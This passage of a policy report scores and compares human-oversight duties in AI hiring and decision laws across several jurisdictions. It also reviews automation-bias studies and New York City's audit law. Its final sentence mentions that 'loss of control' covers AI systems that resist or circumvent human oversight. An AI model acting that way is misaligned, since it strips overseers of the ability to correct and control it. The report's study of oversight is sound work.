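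Until December 2027, the applicant has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only if the click was a token gesture. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, whose law has the same origins, takes a strict view. According to its *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, a person must make every decision about whether a candidate goes on to the next stage. Otherwise, the employer is making automated decisions, so one click for 400 people would fail the test.

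South Korea's answer is the hardest to determine. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) describes a similar case in which company A develops hiring software, B resells it, C recruits with it and D applies for a job. Under the EU AI Act, A and C have the main duties, which protect D. Under the South Korean ministry's guideline, A and B have the duties, and the "user" they must protect is C, the employer. The vendor therefore has to tell the employer about high-impact AI, but nobody has to tell the applicant.

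Park is a law professor at Seoul National University and a member of the presidential council that wants the Act amended. He argues that the Act's phrase "by use of" AI describes employers better than resellers. The employment law firm Littler advises multinational employers to check whether their hiring tools are high-impact. This is sensible if a court might agree with Park.

The recruiter's click may also take the software out of the high-impact category. Park reports that the guideline lists only "fully automated hiring", but Eichen's account suggests that a token review would not be enough to avoid the category. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026) reports that the ministry adopted a revised guideline on 29 January, a week after the version Park cites, so the list may have changed.

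Japan has no oversight duty to apply to this case, but its business guidelines include a similar worked example. In the April 2024 version, MIC and METI describe a model that passes or rejects applicants based on the text of their application forms, with the final decision left to the recruiter. A recruiter could arguably follow this example while approving every result without reading it.

The signed text from the Colorado General Assembly expressly covers rankings and job applicants. The applicant could have a missing year of experience added to her data, but the Act doesn't require companies to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so she would need the human review to challenge her ranking. In California, she may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal, because of the exception for hiring software that works without unlawful discrimination.

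If the recruiter had read all 400 CVs carefully and made her own choices, the EU AI Act would apply in the same way. The duties in South Korea and California and the GDPR's restriction would probably not apply. In Colorado, the result would depend on how much the ranking had influenced her.

### The scores

One reader assigned the scores below, and nobody else has scored the laws independently. The scores cover the text of each named law as of early December 2026, whether or not it applies yet, and the 2024 Colorado text, which the state has since repealed.

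The codebook has no rule for guidance that accompanies a binding law. In this report, such guidance can lower the law's score but not raise it. A South Korean company can reasonably expect the ministry not to enforce a duty that doesn't apply under the ministry's guideline. But nobody can require the company to provide an emergency stop that the guideline only recommends. Draft rules, such as Colorado's, don't count until the authorities adopt them.

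| | Legal force | Coverage | Exemption | Powers | Competence, training, authority | Right to review | Sanction | Plain mean | Force-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | **2.57** | **2.50** |
| Colorado, 2026 text | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | **2.00** | **1.33** |
| Brazil (proposed) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **1.71** | **1.11** |
| Colorado, 2024 text | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **1.57** | **1.00** |
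| California | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **1.57** | **1.00** |
| South Korea | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1.14** | **0.83** |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |

For Colorado's 2026 text, the arithmetic is:

**plain mean = (2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 7 = 14 / 7 = 2.00**

**force-weighted score = (2 / 3) × (2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 6 = (2 / 3) × 2 = 1.33**

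Colorado loses a third of its weighted score because a company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The EU AI Act gets full marks in every row except the right to human review, where it scores zero. An applicant who cares only about that right would rank it below Colorado's law, California's regulations and Brazil's bill.

Colorado's 2026 law scores higher than the law it replaced, although the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as a "lighter-touch" regime. Both assessments are fair, because the codebook does not score the general duties that the legislature dropped, while the new definition of human review earns points in two rows. A scale that covered AI regulation as a whole could easily reverse the order.

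South Korea scores low because its law states the supervision duty in a single phrase. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Enforcement Decree also requires a company to name a responsible manager and provide contact information. That requirement earns no points because a named manager may lack competence, training and authority.

South Korea scores 3 for coverage because its Act reaches six of the eight domains: work, credit, education, health care, public benefits and criminal investigation. That score may look generous, since the ministry has said that few current uses apart from highly automated cars qualify as high-impact, according to Park. The coverage row doesn't reflect this because it counts the domains a law reaches, not the number of systems in them.

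### Where a second coder might differ

Each of the following scores has a reasonable alternative.

| Score | Reason for it | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| EU, legal force: 3 | Article 26 requires deployers to assign overseers, without a qualifier | 2, because Article 14 provides the overseer's powers "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| EU, exemption: 3 | Adding a person does not change what a system is for | 2, because "proper human review" can help some pattern-detecting tools avoid the high-risk category |
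| South Korea, exemption: 1 | The guideline exempts systems with serious human review, but does not clearly require the reviewer to consider other evidence | 3, because the Act itself contains no such exemption |
| China, legal force: 0 | Software alone could carry out the duty to stop illegal content | 3, if a provider's duty to stop content counts as oversight |
| Brazil, coverage: 2 | The high-risk list reaches five domains | 3, if a loan is an "essential" service |
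| Brazil, powers: 2 | The bill doesn't expressly mention stopping a system | 3, if "intervene" includes stopping it |
| Brazil, sanction: 2 | Fines cannot exceed R$50 million per violation | 3, if a fine of 2% of revenue can exceed that amount |
| Colorado 2024, legal force: 2 | Human review only "if technically feasible" | 3, because the impact assessment had to describe oversight in any case |
| Colorado 2026, coverage: 2 | Exemptions remove most of insurance and health care | 3, because the Act lists both |
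| Colorado 2026, exemption: 3 | The Act turns on whether the output influenced the decision, not on whether a person took part | 2, if the final rules follow the October draft |
| California, legal force: 2 | A business can offer an opt-out instead of a human appeal | 3, because it generally has to offer one of them |

The EU would still rank first if a coder chose both lower scores for the EU and every higher score for the other laws. Its plain mean would drop to 2.29, with Brazil's bill and Colorado's 2026 law next at 2.14. Its force-weighted score would drop to 1.56, with California and Colorado's 2024 law next at 1.50.

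Second place, held by Colorado's 2026 law, is much less secure. If California gets a 3 for legal force, its force-weighted score rises from 1.00 to 1.50, overtaking the 2026 law's 1.33. Giving Colorado's 2024 law a 3 for legal force would also put it ahead of the 2026 law that replaced it. On the plain mean, the 2026 law stays second under either change.

China's score of zero depends on not counting the duty to stop illegal content, in Article 14 of the generative AI measures, as oversight. A coder who counted it would give China 3 for legal force, 3 for the exemption row, 1 for powers and 1 for sanctions. China's two scores would then be 1.14 and 0.83, the same as South Korea's, even though the measures cover none of the eight decision domains. Both formulas have this weakness because they add coverage to the other rows, so a law can score points for duties unrelated to decisions about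 people. Multiplying by coverage, as the force-weighted score does with legal force, would fix this, but it would also lower the scores of narrow laws that are strict within their own field.

Japan's zero is more certain, because its Act contains no oversight duty. A coder could score the business guidelines separately, giving them 1 for legal force, 3 for coverage because they apply to businesses in general, and 3 for the exemption row because they still apply when a person is involved. That gives a plain mean of 1.00 and a force-weighted score of 0.33.

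### How the date changes the ranking

In the next table, the scores for the end of 2024 cover texts that legislators had adopted or were still considering, while those for December 2026 and the end of 2027 cover only duties that companies have to follow by then. Each cell gives the plain mean, then the force-weighted score.

| | End of 2024, on paper | December 2026, in application | End of 2027, in application |
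|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2.57 / 2.50 | 0 / 0 | 2.57 / 2.50 |
| South Korea | 1.43 / 1.17 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 1.14 / 0.83 |
| Japan | No Act yet | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| China | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Brazil | 1.71 / 1.11 (proposed) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Colorado | 1.57 / 1.00 (2024 text) | 0 / 0 | 2.00 / 1.33 (2026 text) |
| California | Not scored, still a draft | 0 / 0 | 1.57 / 1.00 |

At the end of 2024, second place depends on the formula. Under the plain mean, Brazil's bill is second and South Korea is fourth. Under the force-weighted score, South Korea is second because its supervision duty has no qualifier, unlike Brazil's.

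South Korea's Act then lost points even though its article on supervision did not change. In 2024, the ministry had not yet written the guideline that exempts systems with serious human review, so the Act scores 3 in that row for 2024 and 1 afterwards. It loses another point in December 2026 because the ministry has suspended fines. It will regain that point in 2027 if the grace period ends as planned.

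Even so, South Korea has the highest score in December 2026, because every other law in the table scores zero. The EU's AI literacy duty applies, but it covers staff knowledge and does not require anyone to oversee a system. Colorado would have scored above zero if its 2024 law had taken effect on 30 June 2026 as scheduled. The zeros for Colorado and California cover only their broad laws on automated decisions, not narrower ones such as California's rule on health insurance denials, which already applies.

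Colorado will have the highest score from 1 January 2027, unless the xAI lawsuit delays its law. The EU will pass it on 2 December 2027. Brazil will still score zero at the end of 2027, because even a law published now would not bind companies until late 2028.

The EU's score for the end of 2027 applies only to new systems. If the retailer's software falls under the exemption for existing systems, the EU AI Act would still score zero for the rejected applicant.

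### Adding data protection law

The wider comparison adds each jurisdiction's general data protection law and its other binding rules on AI or algorithms, but includes only provisions that could help the rejected job applicant. The coverage row still counts every domain those provisions cover. The comparison also assumes that the recruiter's click does not count as real human involvement. If it does, most of these rights do not apply.

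Only three jurisdictions then have a score above zero in December 2026:

| | Legal force | Coverage | Exemption | Powers | Competence, training, authority | Right to review | Sanction | Plain mean | Force-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | **1.71** | **1.50** |
| China | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | **1.57** | **1.33** |
| South Korea | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **1.43** | **1.17** |

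China rises from zero to second place because of Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law. China scores only 1 for the right to review because the article does not say that a person must look at the case again. A coder who thinks the article implies this would give China a 2, and China would then tie with the EU under both formulas.

South Korea gets a 1 in the same row because of its exceptions for consent and contracts. Its sanction score rises to 2 because the data protection law has a fixed maximum fine for wrongly ignoring a refusal.

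The other four stay at zero. Japan's data protection law has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 20 of Brazil's law does not require a human reviewer. Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants, and California's rules on automated decisions do not yet apply.

By the end of 2027, the AI Act and the GDPR together raise the EU's plain mean to 2.86 and its force-weighted score to 2.83. Colorado scores 2.00 and 1.33 on the same two measures. California scores 1.57 and 1.00, unless the hiring exception applies and removes the duty to offer an opt-out or appeal. The scores for China and South Korea do not change, so China ties with California on the plain mean and with Colorado on the force-weighted score.

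In the EU, an applicant rejected by an older system would still have only the GDPR's protection, which scores 1.71 on the plain mean and 1.50 on the force-weighted score. Colorado would protect her better by the first measure but less well by the second.

### Which rankings hold

A one-point change in one row moves the plain mean by 0.14. The EU and China differ by the same amount in December 2026 when data protection law is counted. Gaps this small don't support a claim that one jurisdiction is stricter than another.

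The next table starts from the scores on paper for today's texts and shows what happens to several rankings when one choice changes.

| Ranking on paper | With the other formula | At another date | With data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU above all the others | Holds | Fails in December 2026 | Holds, but only just in December 2026 |
| Colorado's 2026 law above California | Holds | Holds at the end of 2027; both score 0 in December 2026 | Holds |
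| Brazil's bill above South Korea | Holds for today's texts, fails for those of 2024 | Fails once only applicable duties count | Holds only on the plain mean |
| California above South Korea | Holds | Fails in December 2026 | Holds only on the plain mean, from 2027 |
| China level with Japan | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Japan last or joint last | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The ranking depends more on the date used than on the scoring formula. Changing the formula mostly reorders the laws in the middle of the table, where scores are close. Counting only the duties that apply in December 2026 moves the EU from first place to a tie for last, and no reasonable change to a single score changes the ranking as much.

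## Does a stricter text produce more oversight?

There is no evidence that a higher score in the codebook leads people to catch more errors, partly because most of the scored duties don't apply yet. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss a good share of a system's mistakes even when they have the training and powers that raise a law's score. When companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, as they do under New York City's hiring law, outsiders may also be unable to tell who is breaking it.

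### Green's survey of 41 policies

The main criticism of human oversight mandates is older than any of the AI laws in the comparison. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use. They included the GDPR, Brazil's data protection law and the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Green sorted them by their central principle, from least to most demanding:

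| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An organisation can avoid the rule by adding a token human step |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override software for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

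Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and cites cases where they trusted software too much and where they overrode it badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often reject the advice of risk-assessment software, frequently to detain people it recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

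In the research Green reviews, training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Part of the problem is that an agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

The codebook gives the EU AI Act full marks for the overseer's powers and for competence, training and authority. These closely resemble the elements of "meaningful" oversight that Green considers unproven, so if Green is right, this scoring is a weakness of the codebook.

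Green also argues that mandates make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility because they chose to deploy such a system.

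The survey is a limited guide to today's laws. Green defines oversight as a person's judgement about a particular prediction, so the evidence applies less to employees who watch a system's overall pattern and can stop it. One evaluation Green cites found that child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. Legislators have since partly addressed the complaint about definitions, most fully in Colorado's four conditions for a human review.

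### Institutional oversight

As an alternative, Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which moves the main check to when a public agency decides whether to adopt an algorithm. Green does not propose removing people from decisions.

The agency would first have to justify its plan in writing. It would consider whether the use is acceptable at all, how much individual judgement the decision needs, and how reliable the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is reliable, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make the results worse.

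For anything in between, the agency would need evidence that staff can oversee the software and make better decisions with it. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the software, followed by monitoring once it is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need similar approval from the city council to use surveillance technology.

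This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. But it would be slow and expensive for a small agency, and private employers and banks have no obvious equivalent of the approval stage. A law could still require private companies to produce the evidence.

### How often do reviewers catch errors?

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for failed oversight, cites a study in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of the clinicians' errors, not the rate at which they accepted the AI's mistakes.

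In the study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined the same 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without. The researchers randomised the order and left 14 days between the rounds. They told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely. The screen also displayed the AI's confidence in each diagnosis. The clinicians therefore had much of what an overseer would get under Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

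With AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of the 8,000 assisted readings, which ended as follows:

| Clinician's answer without AI | Clinician's answer with the wrong AI diagnosis | Share of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

The share of the AI's errors that did not become the clinician's error is:

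**(5.3 + 0.8) / 9.1 = 67%**

Clinicians therefore reached the right answer in about two thirds of the cases where the AI was wrong. The 45.5% is the second row's share of the remaining errors (132 of 290). Without AI, the same clinicians had made roughly 1,000 errors.

Even the 132 may overstate the AI's influence. In the third row, clinicians moved from a wrong answer to a right one even though the AI was wrong, so some answers probably changed between rounds by chance. A third round, again without AI, would have shown how often that happens.

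These results are better than Green's argument would predict. The AI alone was right about 91% of the time, so clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. But automation bias affected clinicians at every level of expertise. The 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards all denied that the AI had misled them. An employer therefore can't rely on its overseers' own accounts to establish that they resist automation bias.

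The clinicians did worst when the AI was unsure. When it put the chance of a tear between roughly 5% and 53%, they were less accurate with its help than without it. The researchers proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis wherever it was more likely to mislead than to help, and estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They based the estimate on existing answers and did not run a new trial.

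Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied the same remedy for a different problem, predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, they found that withholding poor predictions can improve the results clinicians and AI achieve together. If the remedy works in practice, a duty on the software's maker could achieve more than a duty to train its users.

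Explanations have a weaker record. A study led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. According to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the model also explained its predictions, the loss was still about nine points. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reported the conclusion that explanations, a common safeguard, did not mitigate the problem. With a standard model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by more than four points, so the quality of the system mattered more than the overseer's ability to interpret it.

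All these experiments concern medicine, where researchers can usually establish the right answer. For the knee scans, they used the findings from surgery or, if the patient had not had surgery, the judgement of three specialists. An employer has nothing comparable, because it never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### How could a regulator test compliance?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

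| Method | What the tester does | What it costs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Confirms that overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button | Little time or expertise | The arrangements exist |
| Detection test | Watches overseers use the system for a set time and counts the errors they catch | Specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the overseers' time | How well these people oversee this system |
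| Comparison of designs | Tries out different explanations, training or working conditions | More participants, and often several studies | Which arrangement works better |

A checklist can grow indefinitely, since an auditor could also ask about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Experiments are more informative, but their results may not apply in another workplace. Nobody has settled how often a company should repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

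They also warn that, without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. Small companies, by contrast, may avoid useful software if they can't tell what the law requires.

Suppose a retailer tests a recruiter by planting 40 errors in a set of rankings, such as an applicant whose degree the software has failed to read. The recruiter catches 24 of them, or 60%. An approximate 95% margin of error, where *n* is the number of planted errors, is:

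**1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)**

With 40 errors, the margin of error is 15 percentage points, so the recruiter's true detection rate could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. With 400 errors, the margin falls to about five points, but the test takes far longer. The retailer must also count false alarms, because a recruiter who rejected every ranking would catch all 40 errors.

Trials with professionals can be fairly small if researchers pool the results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of a prompt intended to make doctors scrutinise AI advice, used 72 physicians and six patient cases, for a total of 432 assessments. A large software company or a regulator could run a trial of that size, but most employers could not.

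Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, considers paperwork a poor measure of people's ability to override a system, and argues that this ability declines when the software is good. Bauer would instead have the provider promise to compensate the client if its human backup fails. If a failure would cost the client €100,000 and the client could prove it only half the time, the provider would have to promise €200,000 for each proven failure to cover the client's average loss. But courts may refuse to enforce a sum so far above the loss, and the provider may not have the money.

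### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, shows that a firm duty may achieve little if companies control whether it applies. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year, to publish a summary and to notify applicants. It does not require human oversight. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, but no result makes the tool illegal under this law.

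The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. The human-review exemptions in South Korea and California depend on similar internal facts about the company.

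For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers did not conclude that the rest had broken the law, because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the law, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. They call this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but not those that don't, *null compliance*.

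Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 bias audits published by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that over 98% used applicant tracking software. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap does not show how many companies broke it. Most of the audits reported no sign of unequal treatment under a common rule of thumb, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. But the data lacked the race or sex of many applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that including these applicants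 could often have changed the result.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, likewise concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, covering July 2023 to June 2025, found that enforcement was weak too, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same material. The department relied on complaints to start investigations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it.

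The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, and its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions one of several priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Enforcement of a law can therefore change a great deal without any change to its wording.

New York's experience also suggests that the codebook should record whether a company that considers itself exempt must create a public record of that decision. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that decides its listed system is not high-risk must still register it. New York employers don't have to declare such a decision, so researchers cannot count how many consider themselves exempt.

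### What mandates can do even if reviewers miss errors

Defenders of mandates can reply that catching errors is only one of their purposes. A mandate also assigns responsibility, creates records and can give people a way to appeal.

The argument about responsibility is stronger for some laws than others. Green fears that junior staff will take the blame, but under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the authorities would fine the employer, not the recruiter. The employer could still discipline the recruiter, as the Detroit police did with the detective and commanding officer after the false arrest.

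Records are useful even if nobody has measured how accurate the reviewers are. If a recruiter approved 400 rankings in one minute, an authority can conclude from the logs that nobody reviewed them. Colorado's August draft rules go further by requiring companies to record the reviewer's evidence and reasons.

Appeals may be the best answer to Green's point that checking a prediction is harder than making one. An overseer who has only the software's data must judge it better than the software does, but an appeal may give the reviewer new information. In Colorado's tenant example, the reviewer doesn't need to be better than the software at predicting missed rent to see that its data were incomplete.

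Green responds that many people will be unable to use a right to review. The right's value therefore depends partly on how many people use it, which the wording of a law does not show.

### Which data would answer the question?

A codebook can show what a law demands, whom it binds and how those demands change over time. Each of its rows leaves a practical question open:

| What a coder can read in the text | What somebody has to measure |
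|---|---|
| Whether a company must assign an overseer | How many companies have done so |
| Which powers and training the overseer must have | How many errors overseers catch, and how many correct results they overturn |
| Whether human review removes the duty | How many companies rely on the exemption, and what their reviewers do |
| Whether people can request a human review | How many ask, how long it takes and how many decisions change |
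| The maximum fine | How many investigations and fines there are |

How often reviewers override the software is the easiest number to collect, but by itself it is a poor measure of oversight. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that reviewers are leaving the decision to the software. But if the software is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override only 2% of its results. A careless reviewer who overrode a random 2% would have the same rate and catch almost none of the errors.

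Researchers will be able to make better comparisons once Colorado's and California's duties start on 1 January 2027. They could study the same hiring software before and after that date, and compare offices in these states with offices elsewhere. They would need access to company records, which none of the scored laws guarantees. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders related research into how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees.

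## Is the pattern convergence, divergence or a race?

The scores show no clear convergence or divergence between the end of 2024 and December 2026. The EU, South Korea and Colorado all postponed or softened parts of their AI rules during that time. These changes are weak evidence of a race to the bottom, because the reasons on record are mostly domestic and the oversight provisions remained more intact than many of the related duties.

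### How each hypothesis could fail

*Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) sets out a standard political science test of whether countries' policies are becoming more alike. It defines convergence as a fall in the standard deviation, or *spread*, which measures how far a set of scores lies from its average. A change in the average shows the direction, toward stricter or looser rules. If every country tightens its rules by the same amount, the average rises but the spread stays the same.

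| Hypothesis | Spread | Average | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Falls | Either direction | None |
| Divergence | Rises | Either direction | None |
| Race to the bottom | Either direction | Falls | Governments respond to one another |
| Race to the top | Either direction | Rises | Governments respond to one another |

A race needs the extra evidence because similar changes can have unrelated causes. Holzinger and Knill compare this with people who open their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm, each reacting to the rain and not to the others. They distinguish five reasons why policies grow alike:

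- *Imposition*: a more powerful outside body forces a government to change its rules. Federal pressure on a US state is a close match.
- *International harmonisation*: governments have a legal obligation to adopt the same rules, as EU member states do.
- *Regulatory competition*: governments fear losing business to places with lighter rules.
- *Transnational communication*: governments learn from one another, copy one another or follow an international body's advice.
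- *Independent problem-solving*: governments face the same problem and reach similar answers without consulting each other.

Regulatory competition is the classic cause of a race to the bottom, although governments could also start one by copying each other's delays.

In the theories that Holzinger and Knill review, competition usually weakens rules on how companies work, because those rules raise local costs. But rules on products can become stricter if a strict country can keep out goods that don't comply. A design duty resembles a product rule, since a software company has to meet it to sell in the EU, wherever the company is based. An operator duty is closer to a rule on how companies work, so if governments were competing for business, operator duties should weaken first.

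Some changes can't be classed as stricter or looser. Holzinger and Knill warn that it rarely makes sense to call one type of policy instrument stricter than another, and Colorado replaced one type with another when it switched from risk management duties to individual rights.

### What the scores show

Six jurisdictions can be compared at every date if Japan counts as zero before it had an AI law. California has no score for the end of 2024, when its regulations were still a draft. For the texts that existed at that date, the plain means give:

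**average = (2.57 + 1.43 + 0 + 0 + 1.71 + 1.57) / 6 = 1.21**

The spread is the square root of the average squared distance from 1.21:

**spread = √((1.84 + 0.05 + 1.47 + 1.47 + 0.25 + 0.13) / 6) = 0.93**

The same calculation for the other dates and for the force-weighted scores gives:

| What the scores cover | Date | Plain mean: average | Plain mean: spread | Force-weighted: average | Force-weighted: spread |
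|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, including Brazil's bill | End of 2024 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Texts, including Brazil's bill | December 2026 | 1.24 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Duties that apply | End of 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duties that apply | December 2026 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Duties that apply | End of 2027, as scheduled | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The number of jurisdictions in this table whose oversight duties apply rose from zero at the end of 2024 to one in December 2026. Comparing the 2024 texts with the duties that apply in December 2026 would suggest a race to the bottom, with the average falling from 1.21 to 0.17 and the spread from 0.93 to 0.37. That would be misleading, because no company had to follow any of the duties in those texts at the end of 2024.

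If the current timetable holds, both the average and the spread of applicable duties will rise sharply by the end of 2027. The wider spread is divergence in a technical sense, but it mostly reflects when duties start to apply. The EU's score, for example, is due to rise from 0 to 2.57 on a single day in December 2027 without any new decision by its lawmakers.

The texts therefore better show what legislators chose, and their scores barely changed. The average changed by 0.03 and the spread by 0.04, far less than the 0.14 that one disputed point adds to or takes from a single law's score. South Korea lost two points when its ministry exempted systems with serious human review, and Colorado gained three from its new definition of such review. In the force-weighted version, these two changes cancel exactly.

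With so few cases, the result also depends on which ones are included:

| Jurisdictions included | Average on paper, 2024 to 2026 | Spread on paper, 2024 to 2026 | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six above | 1.21 to 1.24 | 0.93 to 0.97 | Slight upward divergence |
| Without Colorado | 1.14 to 1.09 | 1.01 to 1.00 | Slight downward convergence |
| With California, counted as 0 in 2024 | 1.04 to 1.29 | 0.96 to 0.91 | Upward convergence |

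Each row would support a different conclusion. Counting California's draft as zero is also debatable, since Brazil's bill earns points before adoption. These results are too weak to confirm a hypothesis, and they can't identify a cause. In *Environmental Policy Convergence*, Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) set out to compare harmonisation, communication and competition as explanations for changes in environmental policy. Six AI laws and three dates are far too little data for such a comparison.

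### The twenty-jurisdiction mapping

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* has a larger sample, but it covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, rather than software that makes decisions about people. The sample is limited to jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. It includes the EU, South Korea, Japan and Brazil.

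Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 and found 101 relevant documents, from statutes to national strategies and bills. They looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessment of systemic risks, meaning risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions and the means of detecting a breach
- reporting of serious incidents

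If a completed search found nothing in an area, this was recorded as a confirmed absence. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The final dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

The main finding is that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Eleven of the twenty have at least one provision in all four areas. But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions at all. The EU has 26 binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half of the total. Brazil's come from judicial, electoral and criminal rules, because its AI bill is not yet law.

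The EU and South Korea both use computing thresholds to identify the most powerful models, but their rules cover different sets of models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and requires the model to meet two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall into the EU's category but not South Korea's.

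This is convergence in a looser sense than Holzinger and Knill's, because the mapping covers a single date. It shows how similar the rules are now but not whether they have become more similar. The researchers suggest repeating it after twelve months. They also caution that their sample is not representative and that they built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look especially complete.

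Human oversight was not one of the four areas, so the 22% is not the share of oversight duties that bind companies. Oversight appears mainly in the definition of "loss of control", which includes systems that resist or circumvent human oversight.

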